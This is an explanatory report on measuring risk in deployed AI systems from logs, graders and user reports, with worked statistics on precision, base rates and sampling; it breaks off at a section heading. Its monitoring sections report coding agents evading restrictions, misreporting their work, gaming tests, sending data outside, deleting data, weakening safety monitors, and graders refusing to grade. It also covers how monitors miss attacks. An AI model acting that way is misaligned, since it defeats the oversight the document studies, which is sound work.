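# Using data analytics to assess risk in deployed AI systems: methods, metrics and limits

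## What a provider can observe once an AI system is in use

Companies that run AI systems record what people ask the systems and what the systems do in response. Analysts use these records to assess risk by counting how often a system behaves dangerously, looking for unexpected kinds of problems, and checking whether the system's behavior has improved or worsened since the last change. Most published evidence concerns large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, because the companies that run them have released the most detailed measurements.

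### Who holds the records and who judges the risk

A provider is a company that develops an AI system or runs it as a service. The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority (European Commission, *Article 3*). If a hospital buys a note-taking assistant, the hospital is a deployer, while the software firm that sells the assistant and the laboratory that developed its underlying language model are both providers. Each sees a different part of how the system is used. The laboratory receives the text that the assistant sends to its model but does not learn what the doctor did with the notes. The hospital knows this but sees nothing of the model's other customers.

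*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that regulations and standards mostly give providers the main duty of monitoring. Other people must decide whether the risk is acceptable: boards and risk committees inside the company, regulators, and outside reviewers. These overseers usually work from figures the provider has computed.

Providers also test their systems before release, but these tests are better at showing that a system can fail than how often it will. Suppose testers pick 500 prompts because earlier models failed on them, and the new model fails on 50. The 10% failure rate applies only to those prompts. If one real request in 10,000 resembles them, such requests account for about one failure per 100,000 requests in use. The test also can't reveal failures on requests that nobody thought to try. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams,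 Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes both problems and adds a third: models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Only production traffic, the real requests and responses of a system in use, has the right mix of requests.

### How NIST describes monitoring

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the field in March 2026. Its authors, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, define the post-deployment period as the time after a system goes into at least partial working operation. Monitoring is any type of measurement in that period, whether continuous or not. They limit the term to the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, which leaves out broader matters such as economic trends or how many firms have adopted AI. Within that scope they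 distinguish six categories:

- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- Operational: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: is it transparent to the people who use it, and is its output of high quality?
- Security: where is it vulnerable to attacks and misuse?
- Compliance: does it adhere to the relevant laws, standards and guidelines?
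- Large-scale impacts: does it have wide downstream effects, and do they promote human flourishing?

The categories overlap, as the paper acknowledges. A chatbot that helps someone write a fraudulent email has a security problem and probably a compliance problem, since the request breaks the provider's usage policy.

The survey draws on 87 papers and three workshops, held in April and May 2025 with more than 200 participants from government, industry and universities. Its main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are "nascent". One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and others did not know what an organisation should do after finding an anomaly. In its announcement, *New Report*, NIST called AI monitoring "a vast and fragmented space".

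This is a catalogue of what practitioners find difficult, and it doesn't measure how well any company monitors its systems. The literature search stopped in June 2025, before some of the most detailed provider studies came out. A later review, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), similarly found no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most general AI systems, though it left out monitoring itself to keep the review manageable.

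### Hazard, harm and risk

The OECD's *Name it to tame it* proposes definitions for the events that monitoring is meant to catch. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, a chatbot stating a dangerously wrong dose of a medicine is a hazard, and it leads to an incident if the user takes the dose and falls ill. The provider's records will contain the wrong dose but seldom the illness, so analysts using those records mostly count hazards.

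The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Ziosi and colleagues trace much the same definition to ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writing safety standards. A company's board may be used to the definition in ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, which is the effect of uncertainty on objectives. That definition covers lost sales and even opportunities. Two people can therefore mean different things by "high risk", one thinking of injured users and the other of the share price.

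A metric is a number that an analyst computes from records by a fixed rule. Most useful metrics are rates, which divide the number of cases by a total, called the denominator. The choice of denominator matters because different rates can all be correct for the same records, yet lead a provider to respond quite differently. If 500 users send 10,000 messages in a week and ten of those messages seek help with a crime, the rate is 0.1% of messages. The rate per user is 0.2% if one person sent all ten, and 2% if ten people sent one each.

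### The records and what each can show

Conversation logs are the richest record. They hold the user's messages and the system's replies, so an analyst can read what happened or run a new grader over old text. A grader is any automatic tool that labels conversations, from a small classifier to a large language model. But the text is not kept forever. According to *How long do you store my data?*, a help page for consumer accounts, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, removes deleted chats from its storage within 30 days. If its automatic systems flag a chat, it may keep the text for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven. After two years, an analyst may therefore have a score without the text needed to check it.

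Analysts can also use logs to find patterns that no single conversation shows. In one known attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. Each looks like an isolated attempt until an analyst sees them together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as a reason for a change in June 2026. The company now keeps the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days on every platform, including for business customers who had previously arranged for no storage.

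When an AI system works as an agent, it runs code, sends messages and operates other software, and the provider may have a log of these actions, known as tool calls. The log is good evidence of what the system tried to do, but weaker evidence of the results. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own products on Claude. Claude itself graded the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That figure is reassuring, but the researchers could not link separate calls into a session, tell whether a financial trade that Claude ordered went through, or see whether a person checked the work afterwards. They could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, but that is only one product, and people use it overwhelmingly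 for software.

Automatic flags are labels that detection software attaches to traffic. Software can check far more traffic than people can read, but each detector finds only the kinds of content it was designed to find. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) lists 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation, for January to June 2026. In 12,614 cases, software matched a file to known abuse material by its digital fingerprint. In another 2,018, a classifier flagged material that had no such match. The second figure depends on how good the classifier is, and neither figure includes material that both methods missed.

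User ratings can provide direct evidence of trouble because they come from the people using the system, but very few users give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), and in 2% of conversations. In *UXBench* (2026), a study of AI assistants, researchers found only 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions, but 10,337 cases of users repeating a question and 4,773 of users rephrasing one. The researchers detected repeats by similarity of wording, so some of those users will have had reasons other than dissatisfaction. Even so, the gap is too wide for a provider to treat a lack of complaints as evidence that all is well.

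The few ratings that providers receive are also a skewed sample. A participant in the NIST workshops expected pop-up surveys to draw answers only from unhappy people. Other users may reward behaviour that is bad for them. In May 2025, OpenAI explained a ChatGPT update that had made the model too eager to please. It wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it believed that training on users' ratings had contributed to the problem. Ratings can therefore miss flattery, because the users who receive it may enjoy it.

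Account bans record what the provider did about misuse, so they are an imperfect measure of how much misuse there was. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it reported in January for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The increase doesn't establish that misuse rose, because the company gives no total number of accounts and no reason for it. There may have been more users, better detection, stricter rules, or a wave of automated sign-ups. Some bans may not involve dangerous use, because Anthropic can also ban people for using Claude from an unsupported region. Appeals are a little more informative because the company reports how many were filed as well as how many succeeded. Users won about 3% of appeals in the earlier period (1,700 of 52,000) and about 11% in the later one (42,000 of 398,000). The newer bans may have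 included more mistakes, but a change in who appeals, or in how the company reviews appeals, could also explain the higher success rate.

The last source is reports from outside the company, which come from users, researchers, journalists and public incident databases. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reporting as the second pillar of its system, alongside the company's own detection. Outside reports can show what happened to someone after a conversation ended, which the provider's other records mostly cannot. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* credits public databases with revealing incidents that providers' monitoring may miss. However, these databases are of little use for measuring how often incidents occur. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) points out that their entries are typically news events,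 so counting them gives only an approximate frequency of such events. The count will overstate how common a problem is if reporters find it interesting, and may omit less newsworthy problems that affect thousands of people.

### Counting a grader's mistakes

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so most rates depend on a grader. Graders flag some harmless conversations and miss some bad ones. For example, if 50 of 1,000 conversations contain a problem, and the grader flags 60 and is right about 45 of them, it has flagged 15 harmless conversations and missed 5 bad ones.

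| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No problem | 15 | 935 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that have the problem, 45 of 60, or 75%. One in four of the flagged conversations a reviewer reads will therefore be harmless. Recall is the share of problem conversations that the grader flags, 45 of 50, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the grader flags, 15 of 950, or about 1.6%.

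The three figures have different denominators and are easy to confuse. A company could truthfully advertise that this grader wrongly flags fewer than 2% of harmless conversations, even though a quarter of its flags are false alarms. The share of conversations flagged also overstates the problem's prevalence, which is the share of conversations in which it occurs. The grader flags 6% of conversations, but the prevalence is 5%.

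All this assumes that somebody knows which 50 conversations have the problem, but in a working system nobody does, at least at first. People have to read a sample and label each conversation, and they may disagree. Rao and colleagues list the shortage of trustworthy labels, known as ground truth, among the barriers to monitoring.

The data pass through five stages between the log and the overseer: record, label, rate, judgement and report. In the example, the provider stores the 1,000 conversations and the grader flags 60 of them. An analyst corrects that count for the grader's mistakes and divides by the total, which gives a rate of 5%. Someone then has to judge whether 5% is acceptable. That depends on the kind of error, because a dangerous drug dose in 5% of conversations is a far greater risk than a clumsy translation in 5%. Finally, the provider reports its conclusion to a board or a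 regulator, whose members may see the 5% but not the 15 false alarms and five missed conversations.

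## How automatic graders sort conversations and agent runs by risk

The grader in the last example sorted 1,000 conversations, and one in twenty had a problem. A large provider may have to sort millions to find a problem that occurs in one of every 10,000. Staff first write down what counts as a problem and build a grader from that description. The grader scores each conversation or agent run and flags those above a threshold. Often a grader that is cheap to run checks everything, and a stronger one rechecks only what the first one flagged. Each remaining flag gets a severity level, which determines whether a person reads the conversation or run, and how soon.

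### From a written policy to a score

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the written policies behind OpenAI's mental health measurements. These policies, which OpenAI calls taxonomies, detail what sensitive conversations look like and how the model should respond. The one on emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use of ChatGPT from an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. A psychiatrist might draw the line elsewhere, but a written definition lets different reviewers try to apply the same standard.

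The wording of a policy affects the resulting numbers. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The second definition is broader, so dividing one figure by the other does not give a meaningful number of messages per affected user.

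A policy must also specify how much text the grader judges at once. Checking single messages takes little compute and works for a request that is clearly dangerous on its own, but it works less well for a user whose state worsens over an hour. In a post about recognising context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI notes that signals can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary talk. A grader that reads whole conversations can detect more of these signals, but it has to process far more text.

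There are two common ways to turn the policy into a grader. One is to train a small classifier on thousands of examples that people have labelled according to the policy. It costs little to run, but if the policy changes, staff have to relabel examples and train it again. The other is to give a large language model the policy and the conversation and ask it for a judgement. This costs more per conversation, but staff can revise the grader by editing its instructions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that it is now common to monitor agents with a language model, which reviews their actions, their written reasoning or both.

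Language models sometimes refuse to act as graders. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, asked two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, to grade logs of misbehaving agents, and both refused. The researchers suspected that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept the original to compare their results with an earlier study. A provider that upgrades its grader to a newer model could have the same problem, and should check that refusals aren't recorded as "no problem found".

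A grader usually outputs a number, say between 0 and 1, which may be far from the actual probability that a conversation is bad. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on a set in which half the conversations are bad, and four out of five conversations that score 0.8 are bad. If harmless conversations outnumber bad ones by 9,999 to 1 in production, the odds that a conversation with that score is bad fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 9,999, or about a 0.04% chance. The score is still useful for ranking conversations, but someone has to decide how high a score must be for a conversation to be flagged.

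### Why rare problems swamp reviewers

Suppose a problem occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, which is about as rare as OpenAI's estimate for messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania (0.01%). Among 10 million conversations, 1,000 would have the problem and 9,999,000 would not. Suppose also that the grader has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would be very good.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
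|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No problem | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,899 | 9,989,101 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 900 out of 10,899, or about 8%. Reviewers will find roughly eleven false alarms for each real case, even though the grader correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless conversations. At five minutes per flag, reviewing every flag will take about 900 hours, including more than 800 spent on harmless conversations.

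The general formula, with prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, is:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When the problem is rare, *p* is tiny and 1 − *p* is close to 1, so precision depends mostly on how *f* compares with *p*. If the false positive rate is ten times the prevalence, most flags will be wrong however good the recall is. Keeping the same grader and changing only how common the problem is gives these results:

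| Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

A grader that works well on spam can therefore be nearly useless for a problem a thousand times rarer. OpenAI compares this to medical screening. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For half the flags in the example to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false flag in every 11,000 harmless conversations.

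### What moving the threshold costs

The provider can cut false alarms by raising the threshold, but the grader will then miss more real cases. The figures below are invented, though the pattern is typical. They cover the same 10 million conversations, and the middle row shows the grader from the example.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Precision |
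|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 0.005% | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 0.50 | 98% | 1% | 980 | 99,990 | 1% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 catches 400 more real cases and adds about 9,500 false alarms, or 24 for each extra case. Lowering it again to 0.50 catches only 80 more, with about 1,100 false alarms for each. Whether the extra cases justify the false alarms depends on the harm. A provider might accept many false alarms to find one more user in danger of suicide, but it would be unreasonable to accept as many to find a mild breach of the terms of service.

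The right threshold also depends on what a flag triggers. If the system blocks a reply automatically, each false alarm interrupts someone who did nothing wrong, so the threshold should be fairly high. A false alarm that goes to a reviewer takes a few minutes to check and sacrifices some of the user's privacy. If an analyst only wants a count, false alarms matter even less, because the analyst can correct the rate for the grader's errors.

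Hall and Thompson found that even the best current graders miss some misbehaviour when the false positive rate is kept acceptably low. They used agent logs from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose reviewers had labelled a subset for misbehaviour. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best graders caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task to get a better score, and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

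Those are good results on a test set. But a grader with the same error rates, applied to 10 million agent runs that included 1,000 cases of sandbagging, would find 800 of the cases and raise 500,000 false alarms. A reviewer would have to read over 600 flags, on average, to find one real case. Hall and Thompson consider the graders they tested extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance.

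### Cheap filters, stronger graders and human review

A stronger grader can make fewer mistakes at the same recall, but running it on everything can be expensive. METR used AI agents to investigate the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a large group of AI agents in 2026. According to Hall and Thompson, the evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). METR spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis, or about $300 per transcript, though the money also paid for work on other files the agents had left behind. An investigator can spend that much per transcript on one serious incident, but no provider could do so for every agent run.

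Many systems therefore run a cheap filter before the stronger grader. Suppose the filter catches 95% of the 1,000 bad conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It passes on 950 real cases and about 100,000 false alarms, so the stronger grader reads only 1% of the traffic. If that grader keeps 95% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms, reviewers receive about 900 real cases and 2,000 false ones. Precision rises from 8% to 31%, while recall is still 90%. At one cent per conversation, the stronger grader would cost about $1,000 instead of $100,000.

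The stronger grader never receives what the filter missed, so if the filter has a recall of 70%, the whole system can't do better than 70%, however good the second grader is. Multiplying the two recalls also slightly overestimates the system's recall, because it treats the graders' mistakes as unrelated, and a conversation that only just passed the filter is probably hard for the second grader too. The provider needs to measure the recall of the whole system, since good recall at each stage doesn't guarantee good recall overall.

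OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain for the company's internal traffic, with four automated layers before the human response: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally as it works, instead of the text the model produces. Those numbers already exist, so probes usually need little extra compute.

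A grader's score reflects its confidence that there is a problem, while a severity level describes how bad the problem would be. A grader might give a high score to a conversation in which a user broke a minor rule and a middling score to one in which a user may be planning an attack. Reviewers should probably read the second conversation first. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that only OpenAI's highest severity level, P0, alerts its security team immediately. In October 2026 the company disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened safety monitoring, and it had rated neither as P0. Many outsiders would have expected a higher rating. A provider's report of no top-level incidents is therefore hard to interpret without its definition of that level.

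Human reviewers then decide whether the flag was right, how serious the case is and what to do about it. Staff can also use these decisions as new labels to improve the grader. But if reviewers read only flagged conversations, staff can't learn from the labels which cases the grader missed, only which flags were false alarms. In the example, the 100 missed cases are among almost 10 million unflagged conversations, so a reviewer who picked unflagged conversations at random would read about 100,000 for each missed case.

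### Testing a grader against human labels

To test a grader, people label a set of conversations and compare their labels with the grader's. Testers build this set with far more bad cases than real traffic contains, for example 500 bad conversations and 500 harmless ones. If they sampled traffic at random and the prevalence were 1 in 10,000, they would have to label 2 million conversations to collect 200 bad ones.

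Recall measured on such a set can carry over to real traffic if the bad cases are like the real ones, but precision doesn't. The grader from the example would flag 450 of the 500 bad conversations and perhaps one harmless conversation, so its precision would be over 99% on the test set but 8% in production. When a vendor advertises a grader with 99% precision, the buyer should ask what share of the test set was bad.

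Measuring the false positive rate takes a sample larger than 500. If the grader flags none of 500 harmless conversations, its true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, which would mean 60,000 false alarms in 10 million conversations. To get a better estimate, the provider can run the grader on 50,000 random conversations and have people read only the ones it flags, about 55 in the example. Nearly all the 50,000 are harmless, so the number of false flags divided by 50,000 is a good estimate of the rate.

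Recall is much harder to measure, because someone has to find bad cases without the grader's help. If testers take them from the grader's own past flags, it will flag nearly all of them again and seem almost perfect. Other sources include user reports, past incidents and examples that testers write or generate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to find AI models cheating on its tests and refined it several times to reduce false positives. AISI also searched for cheating by hand, used those cases to estimate how much the monitor missed, and reported its counts as lower bounds. This is sensible as long as few of the flags are false alarms, which could make the count too high.

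Tests on made-up cases can give very different results for the same grader. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how testers had generated them. A provider that had tested it only on the most favourable set of attacks would have reported a nearly perfect monitor. In METR's logs, testers typically produced the sandbagging cases by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning. Catching 80% of these doesn't show that a grader would catch 80% of the cases in which a model sabotaged its task unprompted.

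Rates measured on deliberately hard cases can also exaggerate an improvement. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 mental health conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. Automatic graders rated 27% of an earlier GPT-5 model's responses as meeting the company's standard, compared with 92% of the new model's. The failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%, while OpenAI estimated a drop of 65% in production traffic.

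### When the experts disagree

All these tests treat the human label as the right answer. That is reasonable for some problems, such as whether a file contains known malware, but qualified people disagree about others. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 model responses in serious mental health situations, and the clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time.

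Some of the clinicians' agreement was probably luck, because two people who label at random also agree quite often. They will agree 50% of the time if each calls half the responses undesirable, and 68% of the time if each calls only a fifth undesirable. In the second case, 71% agreement would be barely better than guessing. OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair" but doesn't give the share of responses that clinicians marked as undesirable, so readers can't tell how much of the agreement was luck.

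A simple model shows how this limits the testing of a grader. Suppose every response has a right label, and each clinician finds it with probability *a*, independently of the others. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

For agreement of 71–77%, *a* must be about 82–87%. If testers compared a perfect grader with a single clinician's labels, it would appear to make mistakes on 13–18% of responses, and they could not distinguish it from a grader that really was wrong that often. If a developer reported 98% agreement with one clinician's labels, the most likely explanation would be that the grader had learned that clinician's habits.

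Collecting more labels per response improves accuracy. If three clinicians vote and each is right 85% of the time, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. However, voting only reduces careless or random mistakes. Some clinicians may believe that a chatbot should always suggest a crisis line, while others think this drives people away. The majority label then records which view was more common in the group. A better remedy is to find where disagreements cluster and rewrite the policy to cover those cases explicitly. OpenAI says it uses disagreement to understand where professional opinions differ.

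The 71–77% figure is for agreement between clinicians on the quality of responses. The prevalence estimates depend instead on judging whether a user is showing signs of psychosis or suicidal intent, and clinicians could agree on that more or less often.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures from a working system of this kind in the post *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. Misalignment here means an agent does something its user or the company didn't want. Shapiro (2026) gives a detailed summary in *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*.

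OpenAI's employees use coding agents every day, and some of these agents can read the code behind their own safeguards. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking at maximum reasoning effort, monitors the full record of each agent run, including every message, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The monitor checks whether the agent's actions fit the user's intent and whether they broke the company's security or compliance rules. It assigns a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of the end of the run, and alerts two safety and security teams if something looks wrong. This is soon enough to contain many problems but too late to stop an agent from deleting a file, and OpenAI plans to add real-time blocking for actions like that.

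In about five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs. OpenAI sorted the behaviour it found by frequency:

| How often | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Common (under 1% of traffic) | Working around restrictions; misreporting what the agent did; leaving doubts out of the final answer |
| Uncommon | Asking for needless confirmation; manipulating a test or score instead of solving the problem |
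| Rare but severe | Sending data to unapproved outside services; destructive actions such as deleting stored data |
| Very rare | Following instructions hidden in retrieved data; trying to plant instructions for a monitor or grader |
| No confirmed case in real use | Sandbagging; sabotage; scheming, in which an agent pursues a hidden goal |

About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and none triggered the highest level. IT Brief UK reports that many of the moderate alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, there was at most about one moderate alert per 20,000 runs.

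This figure does not measure the rate of misbehaviour. "Under 1%" of 20 million runs could be nearly 200,000, so the common problems may far outnumber the moderate alerts, with most of them rated below moderate. The published figures also omit how many of the 1,000 alerts were real cases outside the red-teaming, so the monitor's precision is unknown.

The alerts led to practical changes. In one case, an agent kept looking for ways around an access block, and reviewers found that the developer's instructions had accidentally encouraged this. OpenAI rewrote the instructions, and the behaviour became less frequent but didn't disappear. In another case, an automated loop kept asking a model for the time, and after many repetitions the model began producing instructions for destructive actions. OpenAI judged this to be more like confusion than deliberate manipulation. The monitor could flag the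 strange output, but reviewers had to judge its cause to decide how worrying it was, and another reviewer might have decided differently.

The absence of alerts at the highest level is encouraging, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well the monitor would detect scheming, and nobody has a real case to test it on. In one trial, OpenAI had an agent try to sabotage its code covertly. The monitor caught every attempt, but the company acknowledged that the trial was unrealistically easy in many ways.

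### What the employee reports prove

OpenAI had one check on the monitor that used real cases, because employees sometimes reported an agent's bad behaviour. The monitor had flagged every case they reported, and others that staff would probably have missed.

This is a good way to check the monitor because employees and the monitor look for the same problem separately. The share of employee reports that the monitor also flagged, here 100%, is an estimate of the monitor's recall. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports, which the published accounts don't give.

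If a monitor misses a share *m* of cases, the chance that it flags all *n* reported ones is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With 30 reports, a monitor that misses 10% of cases would still flag all of them about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so a miss rate of nearly 10% is still barely plausible after a perfect result. The table gives the highest miss rate that would produce a perfect result at least 5% of the time.

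| Reported cases, all flagged | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even 300 reports would prove little if the reported cases were easier to spot than the unreported ones, and they probably were. An employee notices when an agent deletes a folder, but may never learn that an agent skipped a check and left this out of its summary. If a monitor catches 99% of 200 obvious cases of misbehaviour and half of 800 subtle ones, its overall recall is about 60%. Yet if employees report 30 of the obvious cases, there is a 74% chance that the monitor will have flagged every one.

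The reports must also be independent of the monitor. If an employee files a report because the safety team asked about a run the monitor had flagged, the match is guaranteed and isn't evidence that the monitor works. OpenAI describes the reports as independent. Finally, the monitor must rate a reported case as severe enough for someone to read it. Otherwise, the statistics would count the case as caught even though no one would have read it.

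Assuming there were more than a handful of reports, the result does rule out a monitor that often misses glaring problems. OpenAI draws a similarly limited conclusion, acknowledging that the monitor may have missed subtler cases and that OpenAI can't yet confidently estimate how many it misses in real traffic without dedicated tests and red-teaming. By October 2026, its page on detecting misalignment listed tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming. The audits are especially useful here because they don't depend on an employee noticing something first.

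An overseer also needs to know more about a monitor than its recall. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators test several claims separately, including whether monitors cover all internal use, whether they would detect a rogue agent and whether they can be trusted. Trust is a concern when a company's model grades agents built on its other models, since they may share blind spots. Coverage matters because recall applies only to the traffic a monitor checks. OpenAI said in March that less than 0.1% of its coding agent traffic was unmonitored, but METR later estimated that coverage of internal agent traffic was roughly 75% to 94%, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

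Graders that read an agent's written reasoning may also lose some of this evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Providers should therefore remeasure a grader's recall whenever they start using a new model.

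## Estimating how often a rare problem occurs

Reviewers can act on a flagged conversation without knowing how many similar cases the grader missed. But to estimate how common the problem is, an analyst has to account for every conversation, including the millions of unflagged ones that nobody will read.

Social media companies faced this problem before AI providers did. Facebook began publishing the prevalence of forbidden content in 2018, and YouTube followed in 2021 with its "violative view rate". Both count views instead of posts, since a post that nobody sees does little harm. Both also have people label a random sample of views, so the result doesn't depend on what their detectors catch. AI providers can do the same with conversations, but some problems they worry about are so rare that even a large sample may contain none.

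### Choosing what to count

The analyst first decides whether to count messages, conversations or users in a given week. This choice affects how much the grader's mistakes matter. Suppose a provider counts a user as affected if the grader flags at least one of their messages that week, and the grader wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. Because each message is another chance for error, the grader will wrongly flag about 0.05% of users who send 50 messages. If the problem really affects 0.07% of these users, about two in five flagged users will be false alarms, even if the grader finds every real case.

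The share of users affected can also depend on the length of the period measured. A weekly rate of 0.07% means that 0.07% of users have the problem over a year if the same people have it every week, but about 3.6% if different people have it each week. A provider would need to follow users over time to know which figure is closer to the truth.

### Reading a random sample

In the simplest method, people read conversations picked at random and divide the number of problems by the number read. Suppose they read 100,000 conversations and find ten with the problem. The estimated prevalence is 1 in 10,000, but another sample might have contained six cases or fifteen. Analysts express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. For a rate *p* measured on *n* conversations, the usual formula is:

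*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here the formula gives a range of 0.4 to 1.6 per 10,000. It is unreliable with so few cases because it assumes that the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. An exact calculation gives 0.5 to 1.8 per 10,000.

The precision of an estimate of a rare problem depends on how many cases people find. The margin of error is about 60% of the estimate with ten cases, 20% with 100 and 6% with 1,000. If the problem occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, people would have to read a million conversations to find 100 cases. At five minutes each, that would take 83,000 hours, or about 40 people working full time for a year.

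The sample also has to be random in the unit the analyst is counting. A random sample of messages contains more from people who write a lot, so the analyst can't use it directly to estimate the share of affected users. Messages from one person also tend to be alike, so ten bad messages from one user are weaker evidence of a widespread problem than ten from different users. The formula ignores this difference and gives too narrow an interval.

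### When nobody finds a case

If a problem occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations and people read 5,000 conversations at random, there is a 61% chance they'll find no cases. The formula above would then give a rate of zero, plus or minus zero, which is clearly wrong.

The analyst can instead calculate an upper limit, as with the employee reports in the previous section. The chance of finding no cases in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives approximately:

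upper limit = 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, finding nothing in 5,000 conversations is consistent with a prevalence of up to 0.06%, six times the true rate in this example. To bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000, people would have to read 30,000 conversations without finding a case.

If a grader searches for the problem, the limit becomes 3 / (*rn*), where *r* is the grader's recall. OpenAI's monitor found no confirmed scheming in tens of millions of agent runs. If there were 20 million runs and the monitor had perfect recall, the rate of scheming would be at most about 1 in 7 million. With 10% recall, the limit would be 1 in 670,000. Nobody knows the monitor's recall for scheming, so we can't tell which limit applies.

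A count of zero also applies only to the conditions tested. ChatGPT's teen mode is supposed to alert parents to dangerous chats. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by the Youth AI Safety Institute at the nonprofit Common Sense Media, reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. With 13 accounts, this is consistent with alerts working up to about 21% of the time (the rule of three, which is less accurate for small samples, gives 23%). The test is small, but large enough to show that alerts were unreliable under those conditions.

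OpenAI disputed that the test conditions were realistic. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news article drawing on Reuters, the company replied that alerts can take hours to activate after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too soon. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts arrived only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Testing accounts linked for a few days, rather than more new accounts, would settle this argument.

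### Correcting the flagged rate

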